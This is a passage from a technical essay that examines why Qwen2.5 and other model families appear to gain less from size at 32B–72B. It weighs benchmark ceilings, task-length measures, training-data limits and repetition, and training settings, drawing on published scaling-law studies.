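Most other tests of models up to about 72B also show smaller gains at the largest sizes. Part of that flattening is unavoidable, because most tests have a maximum score. A few studies measure something without a maximum, such as the length of the problems a model can solve, and their results disagree.

### Qwen2.5 on ordinary benchmarks

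The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the scores of all seven base models on 22 benchmarks. The 72B model beats the 32B model on 18 of them, usually by one to three points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the 22 benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, MATH consists of competition math problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

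| Model size | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 41.6 | 30.5 |
| 1.5B | 60.9 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 37.2 |
| 3B | 65.6 | 34.6 | 42.6 | 79.1 | 42.1 |
| 7B | 74.2 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 85.4 | 57.9 |
| 14B | 79.7 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 56.7 |
| 32B | 83.3 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 58.5 |
| 72B | 86.1 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 91.5 | 59.1 |

All five columns flatten, but a percentage score has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the underlying ability, because it can't exceed 100%. If a score of 50% grew by a fifth with every doubling of model size, it would pass 100% at the fourth doubling.

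One way to remove the cap is to convert scores to odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, a score of 80% gives odds of 4, and odds have no upper limit. If a model's odds double each time its size doubles, a score that starts at 50% rises to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. The gains shrink from 17 points to 5, even though the odds follow a straight line on logarithmic axes.

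On MMLU, the odds of a correct answer rise by 37% from 7B to 14B, by 22% per doubling from 14B to 32B, and by 20% per doubling from 32B to 72B. So the gains slow somewhat after 14B, but only slightly more after 32B.

Growth slows more on MMLU-Pro, where the same three figures are 28%, 14% and 11%. The scores lie between 45% and 58%, where the cap has little influence, and higher scores were possible, since the instruction-tuned 72B model scores 71.1%. This is the clearest sign in the table of a slowdown that a maximum score can't explain. But growth in the odds was already falling among the small models, from 62% per doubling between 0.5B and 1.5B, so the pattern looks more like a gradual curve than a break at 32B.

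The other columns are less regular. On MATH, growth in the odds drops to 7% per doubling between 14B and 32B, then rises to 17% between 32B and 72B. On GSM8K, the 72B model scores slightly lower than the 32B model, but the difference is about 18 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The 72B model's score of 91.5% suggests that the format of the Survival Game, not poor arithmetic, explains the low decay rates on the same problems.

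HumanEval scores appear to plateau, with the 72B model solving only two more of the 164 problems than the 7B model. Yet coding was one of the areas where the failure decay rate stayed closest to a straight line, so whether growth appears to slow within a model family can depend on which measure of coding ability is used. The Qwen Team also reports that the 72B model scores 86.6% after instruction tuning, so the plateau isn't a limit set by size.

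### Ability scales without a maximum

Converting scores to odds is only a rough correction, because the result still depends on which questions a benchmark contains. Some researchers instead use statistics to estimate a general ability from many benchmark results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that these estimates often turn out to be proxies for model size. Using such proxies to test whether ability keeps growing with size would be circular.

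Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by rating the questions separately from the models. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question makes, covering skills such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is. Each rubric has levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They then had GPT-4o use the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

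A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right. The researchers estimate success at, say, level 3 of logical reasoning only from questions that demand no more than level 3 of anything else, so that other demands don't distort the result. An ability has no maximum, so a model that gets nearly everything right can still move up the scale if harder questions exist.

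Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, including two families at several sizes. In both families, they found "clear diminishing return from the second largest to the largest model" on nearly all of the scales. In the LLaMA family, that step runs from 90B to 405B, above the range of the Qwen2.5 bend. The other family is a more relevant comparison because its top step runs from 14B to 32B. It consists of Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 model, meaning that it trained them further on R1's outputs.

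The result is stronger evidence of flattening than it first appears, because the levels are already logarithmic. The researchers define each level by how many people a group would need to very probably include someone able to answer, about 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. If each doubling of model size added the same fraction of a level, that number would grow by a constant percentage per doubling, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Shrinking gains in level therefore mean that the percentage growth itself slows with each doubling.

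The distilled models improve much more slowly between 14B and 32B, even after adjusting for the uneven spacing of the sizes. Their overall accuracy on the questions was 35.3% at 1.5B, 55.5% at 7B, 69.8% at 14B and 74.8% at 32B. The odds of a correct answer therefore grew by 45% per doubling of size from 1.5B to 7B, 85% from 7B to 14B and 23% from 14B to 32B. But the gain from 7B to 14B is so large that the 14B model may be unusually good for its size, which would make the 32B model look weak by comparison.

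The scales may also understate differences between the best models. Few of the questions are extremely hard, and the strongest models still answer some at level 5. Zhou and colleagues fit a curve to estimate the level at which a model's success rate would fall to one half. They anchor the curve at zero success at an imaginary level 20 and give that anchor half of the total weight, so the estimates for strong models depend partly on the curve's assumed shape. More questions at level 5 and above would show whether the 32B model's small advantage is real.

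### Limits that move with time

If model size alone set a limit, the best models of a given size should stop improving. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark, the paper estimated a score that about 2% of models exceed and modelled how this score changed with size and release date.

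For 13B models, the estimate on the hardest problems in MATH rose from 3% to 94% over the period, and the estimate on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Small models are thus close to the maximum on hard mathematics, but larger models keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge.

Both limits moved over the whole period, but they behave differently when training compute is held constant. Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods and checked whether the best scores for a given amount of compute in one period held in the next. They held on MMLU-Pro, to within two percentage points in the share of models below the limit, but newer models kept passing the old limit on hard mathematics. Much of the improvement in 13B models' MMLU-Pro scores probably came from more training compute, while their mathematics scores also benefited from better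 methods.

These results count against a permanent limit at any particular size, especially in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about whether gains slow from 32B, because the model of size and date uses a single slope for all sizes at a given date and so could not detect such a slowdown. It does estimate that, on both benchmarks, size had a larger effect on the odds of a correct answer at the end of the period than at the start. If extra parameters were becoming less useful as training improved, one would expect that effect to shrink.

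Scores can also stay flat because models haven't begun to learn a task. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that two older families, OPT and Pythia, stayed at 19% to 20% on mathematics questions from MMLU at sizes up to 30B, even though their loss fell by 31%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Flat scores below that level can't show where better models would stop improving. Qwen2.5-3B, a tenth the size of a 30B model, scores 62.5% on MMLU's science and mathematics questions.

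### How long a problem can a model solve?

Another way to avoid a maximum score is to keep making the problems longer. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning* with five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models between 1.5B and 70B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models had to add a list of numbers, find the item at a given position in a list, check whether brackets were properly nested, and decide whether a string contained an even or odd number of ones.

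The researchers generated 100 problems of each length, from 2 items to 500. Success rates fell roughly exponentially with length, towards a floor for very long problems. The researchers therefore summarised each language model by the length over which its success rate above that floor falls to 37% of its starting value. The table gives these lengths at the recommended randomness setting, using whichever of two statistical models better predicted held-out results for each task.

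| Task | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 |
| Finding an item | 75 | 202 | 615 | 287 | 679 |
| Checking brackets | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 |
| Even or odd | 25 | 81 | 57 | 42 | 103 |

For addition, length grows as model size to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so each doubling of size multiplies the length by about 1.6. Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns because length grows less than proportionally with size. The slowdown reported for the largest Qwen2.5 models is more severe, since each doubling of size adds less than the one before.

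The fit assumes a power law, so it can't by itself rule out flattening. The slopes between the individual estimates for neighbouring sizes are more informative. They are about 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7, and the slope from 32B to 70B is almost exactly the average. There is therefore no sign of a slowdown on addition at the largest sizes.

Results on the other tasks are much less regular. In finding an item, the 32B model handles lists less than half as long as the 14B model does, and two of the estimated lengths exceed that of any list tested. The bracket results are almost flat from 7B upward, with an exponent of 0.07 and an interval that includes zero. But that task has only two possible answers, so a model can score 50% by guessing. On very long strings, the larger models level off near 50%, while the smaller ones often fail to answer and level off near zero. The preferred fit gives each model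 its own accuracy floor, so part of the benefit of size appears in the floor instead of the length.

The last step, from 32B to 70B, also changes the original model from Qwen to Llama, so a difference between the two sizes could come from that change as well as from size. The first four models all started as Qwen models, but they stop at 32B and so don't cover the upper half of the bend.

### Small errors over long tasks

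*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that flattening scores can hide steady progress. It points out that a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task. If errors are independent and any one ruins the task, a model with accuracy p per step completes n steps with probability p^n.

A model that is 99% accurate per step and one that is 99.5% accurate have almost the same accuracy on a single step. Over 100 steps, however, the 99% model succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the 99.5% model 61% of the time (0.995^100). If p is the accuracy per step, success falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps for the 99% model and 138 for the 99.5% model, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time.

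Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models gain in this way by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. They ran the task on Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and Gemma3 models from 4B to 27B, and told all of them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

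All the models except the two 4B ones were almost perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have shown a plateau. But the larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the improvement did not appear to diminish with size. The researchers didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in a family. Like the addition results from Laber and colleagues, their results suggest that larger models can handle longer sums even at sizes where scores on short tests have flattened. Their largest model was 32B, so the results don't show what happens between 32B and 72B.

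The experiment also contradicts the simple formula. Qwen3-32B fell below 50% success within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been about 95.5% per turn or less, but it was nearly perfect on the first turn. Accuracy declined as the task went on, partly because the models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The larger the share of wrong answers the researchers inserted into the history, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable to this, although Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not.

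So the 100-step example overstates how many steps these models complete before failing. It can also understate how many a real agent would complete, because an agent that notices and corrects an error doesn't fail at the first one. Even so, when a model already gets most steps right, a percentage score is a poor guide to how much longer a task the next model could complete.

Compounding does not always remove flattening, however. For small error rates, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. If each doubling of model size cuts the error rate by the same percentage, task length therefore grows by a constant percentage. If the percentage cut shrinks as models get larger, so does the percentage growth in length. The table compares two invented model families under the simple formula.

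| Doublings of size | Errors per step, halving each time | Steps at 50% success | Errors per step, falling more slowly | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 17 | 4% | 17 |
| 1 | 2% | 34 | 2% | 34 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 1.2% | 57 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 138 | 0.9% | 77 |

In the second family, accuracy rises from 96% to 99.1% and task length more than quadruples, but task length still falls well below the straight line that the first family follows. Long tasks can therefore correct for the flattening caused by a maximum score, but they would still show a real slowdown in error reduction.

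The failure decay rate excludes the top ten places in the ranking, so it may not reflect the gains in accuracy that let a model complete more steps without a mistake. Models could therefore complete longer tasks at 72B than at 32B even if the decay rate changed exactly as Zhan and colleagues describe.

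## Could too little training data explain the bend?

A larger model can hold more knowledge and skill, but its training has to supply them. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) blame the shortfall at 32B and 72B on both current data and current training techniques, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. The data explanation is easier to check because other researchers have measured how loss depends on the amount of training text.

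### Tokens per parameter

Qwen describes the pretraining dataset for Qwen2.5 as "encompassing up to 18T tokens". This figure covers the whole family, and "up to" could mean that some sizes trained on less. The calculations below assume that every size trained on all 18 trillion tokens, which is 36,000 tokens per parameter for the 0.5B model, about 560 for the 32B model and 250 for the 72B model.

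The usual benchmark for these ratios is about 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. By this benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B had plenty of data, about 12 times the recommended amount.

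But the rule is for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, and a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would still improve with more text. Developers often go far beyond 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. We therefore need to know how much lower Qwen2.5-72B's loss could have been with more than 18 trillion tokens.

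### What the loss formula predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the widely used formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, and the data term, B/D^β, add up to the reducible loss.

But their published coefficients were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) read 240 data points off one of the original paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its coefficients too coarsely. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the original paper's advice. The corrected formula implies about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart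 again. It confirmed that size and data should grow together, and that the original paper had greatly overstated the precision of its fit.

The corrected formula is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

With D fixed at 18 trillion, it gives the following values for the seven Qwen2.5 sizes. The last column is the slope of the reducible loss against model size on log-log axes, written as a positive number, so a higher slope means faster improvement.

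| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Data's share of reducible loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 36,000 | 0.455 | 0.030 | 6% | 0.327 |
| 1.5B | 12,000 | 0.310 | 0.030 | 9% | 0.318 |
| 3B | 6,000 | 0.244 | 0.030 | 11% | 0.310 |
| 7B | 2,571 | 0.182 | 0.030 | 14% | 0.299 |
| 14B | 1,286 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 17% | 0.288 |
| 32B | 563 | 0.107 | 0.030 | 22% | 0.273 |
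| 72B | 250 | 0.081 | 0.030 | 27% | 0.255 |

Extra parameters shrink only the size term, so the fixed data term bends the line just as an irreducible loss would. The slope falls by 22% from the smallest model to the largest, and the curve bends more than three times as sharply at the top of the range as at 0.5B. A fixed dataset therefore produces the general shape that Zhan and colleagues describe, with the small models close to a straight line and the largest below the trend.

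The effect is probably too weak to explain the bend, though. In this formula, the average slope is only 12% lower between 14B and 72B than between 0.5B and 14B. Suppose that each 1% fall in reducible loss raises the failure decay rate by a fixed fraction of 1%. A task whose slope was 0.03 up to 14B would then have a slope of about 0.026 beyond it, and the 72B model would score 0.6% below the line. Even a shortfall four times as large, 2.4%, would be hard to tell from chance on a single task. The formula's slope doesn't fall to half of its unlimited-data value until about 1.3 trillion parameters.

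A fixed dataset also bends the line by helping the small models. For the reducible loss to follow a straight line, the number of tokens would have to grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. If the 72B model kept its 18 trillion tokens, the 0.5B model would get only about 160 billion, and its reducible loss would be 0.62 instead of 0.48. With the small models worse, the 72B model would no longer fall short of the trend, even though its own loss would be unchanged.

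Forecasts for models above 72B therefore depend on whether the training data grows too. Doubling the size of the 72B model would lower the reducible loss by about 16% if the dataset stayed the same, and by 20% or slightly more if tokens grew along with parameters.

These numbers call for some caution because the coefficients come from a different collection of text and predict loss, not the failure decay rate. They also come from models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, so applying them to Qwen2.5 means extrapolating to 36 times as much data. When extrapolating that far, the choice of coefficients matters a lot. With the original ones, before rounding, data's share at 72B would be 45% instead of 27%.

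The standard formula may also have the wrong form. Its data term is the same for every model size, but Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models for *Predictable Scale* and found that the benefit of extra data depends on a model's size. On models outside the range used for fitting, including one with 25 billion parameters, the standard formula was off by 2.68% on average, compared with 0.50% for their more complicated formula. An error of 2.68% in the predicted loss of Qwen2.5-72B would be about 0.05, which is more than the whole data term. Their results also imply that the best number of tokens per parameter rises well above 20 for very large training runs. If so, the standard formula may understate how much a 72B model would gain from more text.

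### Gopher and Chinchilla

Developers have undertrained large models before. Until 2022, they mostly spent extra compute on size and kept the amount of training text at around 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including MMLU, where its average score of 67.5% was more than seven percentage points higher.

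Gopher was severely short of data. By the corrected formula, limited data accounts for 72% of its reducible loss, compared with 48% of Chinchilla's. With 300 billion training tokens, going from 70B to 280B parameters lowers the reducible loss by about 8% per doubling, compared with 21% when data is unlimited. Someone who plotted models from that period could easily have concluded that the benefits of size were running out, when in fact developers had trained the models on too little data.

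So the kind of explanation Zhan and colleagues propose has been right at least once. But Qwen2.5-72B had about 230 times as many training tokens per parameter as Gopher. A model trained on 18 trillion tokens would need about 21 trillion parameters before limited data accounted for as large a share of its reducible loss as it did of Gopher's.

Researchers could test this explanation without training any new models, by measuring failure decay rates on an existing family whose models each trained on only 300 billion tokens. If a shortage of data causes the bend, that family's line should bend much more than Qwen2.5's, and at smaller sizes. In the corrected formula, the slope for such a family falls by 31% between 0.5B and 12B, while the slope for Qwen2.5 falls by only 12% between 0.5B and 14B. If the family's line turned out to be as straight as Qwen2.5's over the same sizes, a shortage of data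 would be an unlikely cause.

### Repeated text

A raw token count can overstate how much a model has to learn from. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) lists this as a weakness of the standard formula, which counts one trillion tokens read 18 times as the same amount of data as 18 trillion different tokens.

Suppose again that decay rates follow reducible loss, and that the slope halves after 14B, as in the severe slowdown considered earlier. The corrected formula produces this result if the 72B model learned only as much from its 18 trillion tokens as it would have from 3.7 trillion fresh ones, while the models up to 14B learned as much as they would have from entirely fresh data. To explain the slowdown, redundancy would therefore have to reduce the largest model's effective data by about four fifths while barely affecting the smaller models.

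Simple repetition doesn't come close. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, many of them on several passes over the same text. An 8.7B model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They estimated the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much as U unique tokens repeated R more times:

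D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Training on the same text four times (R = 3) is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. For 16 passes the multiple is about 10.5, and it never exceeds 16, however many passes are made. If Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens were 4.5 trillion read four times, they would be worth 16.7 trillion fresh tokens, and the data term would rise from 0.0295 to 0.0303.

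This formula doesn't account for repetition doing more damage to larger models, which is important for the bend. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 16 passes over the same text. Too many passes raised the loss, which the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues can't represent. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that, in its simplest version, is proportional to R × N/U. Doubling the number of parameters (N) doubles the penalty unless the amount of unique text (U) doubles as well.

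The penalty for repetition should be small for a dataset as large as Qwen2.5's, because even 4.5 trillion unique tokens would provide more than 60 tokens per parameter for the 72B model. It could be larger in subjects with little text, where developers may repeat a small collection many times within a much larger dataset. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that replacing unique text with repeats raised the loss on both code and medical text, by different amounts. Uneven repetition might explain why the bend appears in some tasks but hardly at all in coding. Checking this would require a breakdown of how often each kind of text appeared in Qwen2.5's training.

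Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues tested this kind of partial repetition in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). They kept 90% of the training tokens unique and filled the other 10% with a small pool of documents, which they repeated from a few times to thousands of times. At the most harmful number of repeats, a 34-million-parameter model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 19% less compute. For a 344-million-parameter model, the figure was 33%. The larger model did worst at about 155 repeats, compared with about 1,400 for the smaller one.

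The data explanation works only if the damage grows with model size, but a 72B model is more than 200 times larger than the largest model in the experiment. Extending the trend that far puts the most harmful number of repeats below one, which is meaningless. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend to make exact predictions for very large models.

### Redundant text

Two documents can also be redundant without sharing any wording. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing gradients, the adjustments a document makes to a model's parameters during training. They altered 1,000 web documents, for instance by translating them into French or Chinese. In weaker models, a document and its translation often produced gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated documents. In more capable models the gradients were much more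 alike, so training on the translation as well taught the model less that was new.

The same dataset is then effectively smaller for a better model. This is the most promising version of the data explanation because it would explain why a family trained on one dataset gains less from size only in its largest models. Kazdan and colleagues also found that documents with very similar meanings become common faster than expected as a collection grows past about 10 million documents. They found that this happens in collections a tenth of that size when the text is synthetic.

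To measure the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues drew documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so models saw some documents repeatedly. The smallest models stayed on their normal trend even with a small pool, while larger ones fell further and further behind it. A forecaster who looked only at the small models would have been too optimistic about the large ones. But the largest model had 344 million parameters, and the experiment used exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case, instead of documents with similar meanings.

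Their theory also suggests what the bend would require. If a dataset contains K distinct meanings, and ρ measures how similar the gradients are for two documents with the same meaning, the number of effectively independent documents can't exceed K/ρ. For the effective dataset to shrink to a fifth of its size between 14B and 72B, ρ would have to be about five times as high in the larger model. That increase seems too large for two models that score 80% and 86% on MMLU.

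Chen and colleagues' sub-scaling study appears to support the data explanation directly. They attribute sub-scaling to redundant text and a poor balance between model size and data. They measured redundancy by grouping similar documents into clusters and calculating how densely the text was packed. The Pile, a standard training collection, had a density of 0.64, which fell to 0.56 after they removed duplicates and to 0.47 after they selected for variety. Models with 100 million and 800 million parameters gained less and less from additional text when it was dense.

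But that comparison adds data to a model of fixed size, while the bend concerns adding parameters with the data fixed. Redundant text could make every Qwen2.5 model worse without bending the line.

The finding about balance is even less helpful, because the imbalance Chen and colleagues describe is an excess of tokens per parameter, not a shortage. They found that loss improved more slowly with compute as the ratio rose to about 50, but that the rate of improvement stayed about the same between 50 and 1,700. The 14B, 32B and 72B models all fall within that range, so this kind of imbalance does not explain why the line bends between them. Only the models at 7B and below fall outside it.

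### Better training on the same data

If too little data caused the bend, more data might not be the only solution. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pre-training under infinite compute* whether a better training recipe could restore the gains from size when the dataset can't grow. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text each, repeating the text as many times as helped.

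With standard settings, the gains from size ran out. The 1.4B model did worse than the 600M one, because it had started to memorise its training text. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The usual value is 0.1, but the two largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times as much. With that change, and with the learning rate and number of passes tuned again for each size, loss fell steadily as the models grew:

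L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Lovelace and colleagues found something similar in their own experiments, where raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%.

This is the best experimental support for the optimistic reading of the bend. Large models fell short of the trend because of how the researchers had trained them, and a known adjustment fixed the shortfall without any new text. With this recipe, no increase in size could take the models below a limit of 3.43. Kim and colleagues then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models and estimated that, with enough large models, the limit would fall to 3.17.

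However, the data shortage in that experiment was far more extreme than any Qwen2.5 faced. The 1.4B model had one unique token for every seven parameters, while Qwen2.5-72B had 250 tokens for every parameter, or more than 60 unique ones even if Alibaba had repeated the whole dataset four times. Very large models can also do well with little text if it isn't repeated too often in training. Using 500 million unique tokens and about the same compute, Lovelace and colleagues got a better result from a 2.2B model after three passes than from a 700M model after ten. Qwen2.5-72B had a thousand times more text per parameter than that 2.2B model, so it would be surprising if a lack of data were the main reason it gained less from its size.

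## Could training methods explain the bend?

Training methods could cause the bend either by lowering the performance of the 32B and 72B models or by raising that of all the smaller ones. Zhan and colleagues consider only the first possibility and don't say which techniques they think are inadequate for large models. The main candidates are distillation, the settings developers choose for each training run, and how they divide a model's parameters between wider layers and more layers.

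### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, often on the probabilities the larger model gives to every possible next token. Suppose Alibaba had distilled every Qwen2.5 model up to 14B and trained the 32B and 72B models on ordinary text. The smaller models would score higher than they would have without distillation, and the two largest would seem to fall short. This explanation requires a sudden cut-off, because if the benefit shrank steadily with each doubling of size, the whole line would become shallower without bending.

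The Qwen Team describes no training of this kind for Qwen2.5, but it used two 72B models from the previous generation, Qwen2, to write some of the training text. This is an indirect form of distillation, and it might help a 0.5B model more than a 72B model, which probably has less to learn from a predecessor of its own size. But the team concentrated this synthetic text on mathematics, code and factual knowledge. If the text caused the bend, scores on coding and factual questions should bend more than scores on most other tasks, but they stay closest to a straight line.

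Alibaba did distil smaller models in the next generation, Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of further training after learning to predict text, while the smaller ones learned from the larger models' outputs. This gave better results than the four stages and took a tenth of the computing time. Even in Qwen3, the report describes distillation only after the base models were complete. A researcher could therefore test how distillation affects the failure decay rate by measuring that rate in each Qwen3 model before and after the later training. If the line bent only after that training, distillation would be a plausible cause of such bends in general, though still not of the one in Qwen2.5.

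Distillation doesn't always favour small models either. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested it during the initial training on text and found that a weaker teacher could improve a stronger student. In one comparison, a 3.8B teacher produced a better student than an 8B teacher did.

### Settings chosen on smaller models

Before a training run, developers choose a learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), a batch size (how many tokens the model processes between updates) and a schedule for changing the learning rate during training. The best values depend on the size of the model and the amount of text, and finding them by trial and error at 72B is too expensive. So the Qwen Team found good values for smaller models and fitted scaling laws to them. The largest ordinary model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had 600 billion tokens.

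The 32B and 72B models are therefore the only two in the family larger than any model in the fit, and they are also the two that fall short. This is the best circumstantial evidence that training methods caused the bend. But the final runs used up to 18 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest experiment, so the team was extrapolating in token count even for the smaller models.

Extrapolating training settings over a similar range of model sizes has worked before. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) searched for the best settings using models of 5 million to 108 million parameters, then used the trend to choose settings for a 901-million-parameter model. Its loss matched their prediction. That model was eight times the size of the largest in the search, a bigger jump than the one from 14B to 72B, which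 is about fivefold.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by training 14B and 32B models on 600 billion tokens at several learning rates and batch sizes. If the 32B model did much better with settings far from those the scaling law predicts to be best, poor tuning would be a likely cause of the bend. Each 32B run would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so few groups could afford the experiment.

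### Why two scaling laws disagreed

In one well-documented case, training choices changed a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50 in 2022. Under the first law, the best use of ten times the compute is a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Under the second, model size and text should both increase by a factor of 3.2.

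Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the earlier experiments and then changing one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. They began with an exponent close to 0.88, the figure Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for batch size. The table shows the results on a large collection of web text.

| Successive change to the experiment | Exponent |
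|---|---|
| Original approach | 0.84 |
| Include the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and batch size for each model, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The final layer turns a model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up, which was so long that some small models reached their ideal amount of training before it ended. The batch size was also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

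These mistakes mostly hurt small models. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest scales, but hardly at all at the largest. The original approach therefore understated how well small models could perform, which exaggerated the benefit of size.

Poor training settings could explain the bend in Qwen2.5 only if they hurt the largest models most. Porian and colleagues found evidence against this, since models became less sensitive to most settings as they grew. One exception was that lowering the learning rate towards the end of training helped more at larger scales, so the largest models in a family could underperform if they were trained without enough learning rate decay. Weight decay is another possible exception, since Kim and colleagues found that larger models needed much more of it when data was very scarce. Training settings can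 therefore produce a bend in this direction, but nothing in the Qwen2.5 report points to a particular mistake.

How researchers count parameters can also change a scaling law. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the original and corrected versions of the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to simulate training runs for models as small as those in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. They left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the version of the formula. The same formula gives about 0.5 when all parameters are counted and large models are included. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

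This effect is too small to explain the bend in Qwen2.5. Embeddings make up about 27% of the 0.5B model and 3% of the 72B model, so leaving them out widens the range of sizes only from 2.16 to 2.28 orders of magnitude.

Fitted laws also depend on which models and stages of training researchers include. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models of many shapes, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and saved them at regular intervals. With one method of fitting, the exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.46 with all the data, 0.50 with only the first 100 billion tokens of training, and 0.80 with only the training after 120 billion tokens. Halving the learning rate moved the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51.

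None of these exponents is the slope of the failure decay rate, so their values can't be applied to it directly. But changes in experimental design shifted them by much more than the 2% or 3% differences that make up the bend. The best form for the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws, and on one large set of training runs its error in predicting larger models was about two thirds lower than that of the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues.

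### Wider layers or more layers

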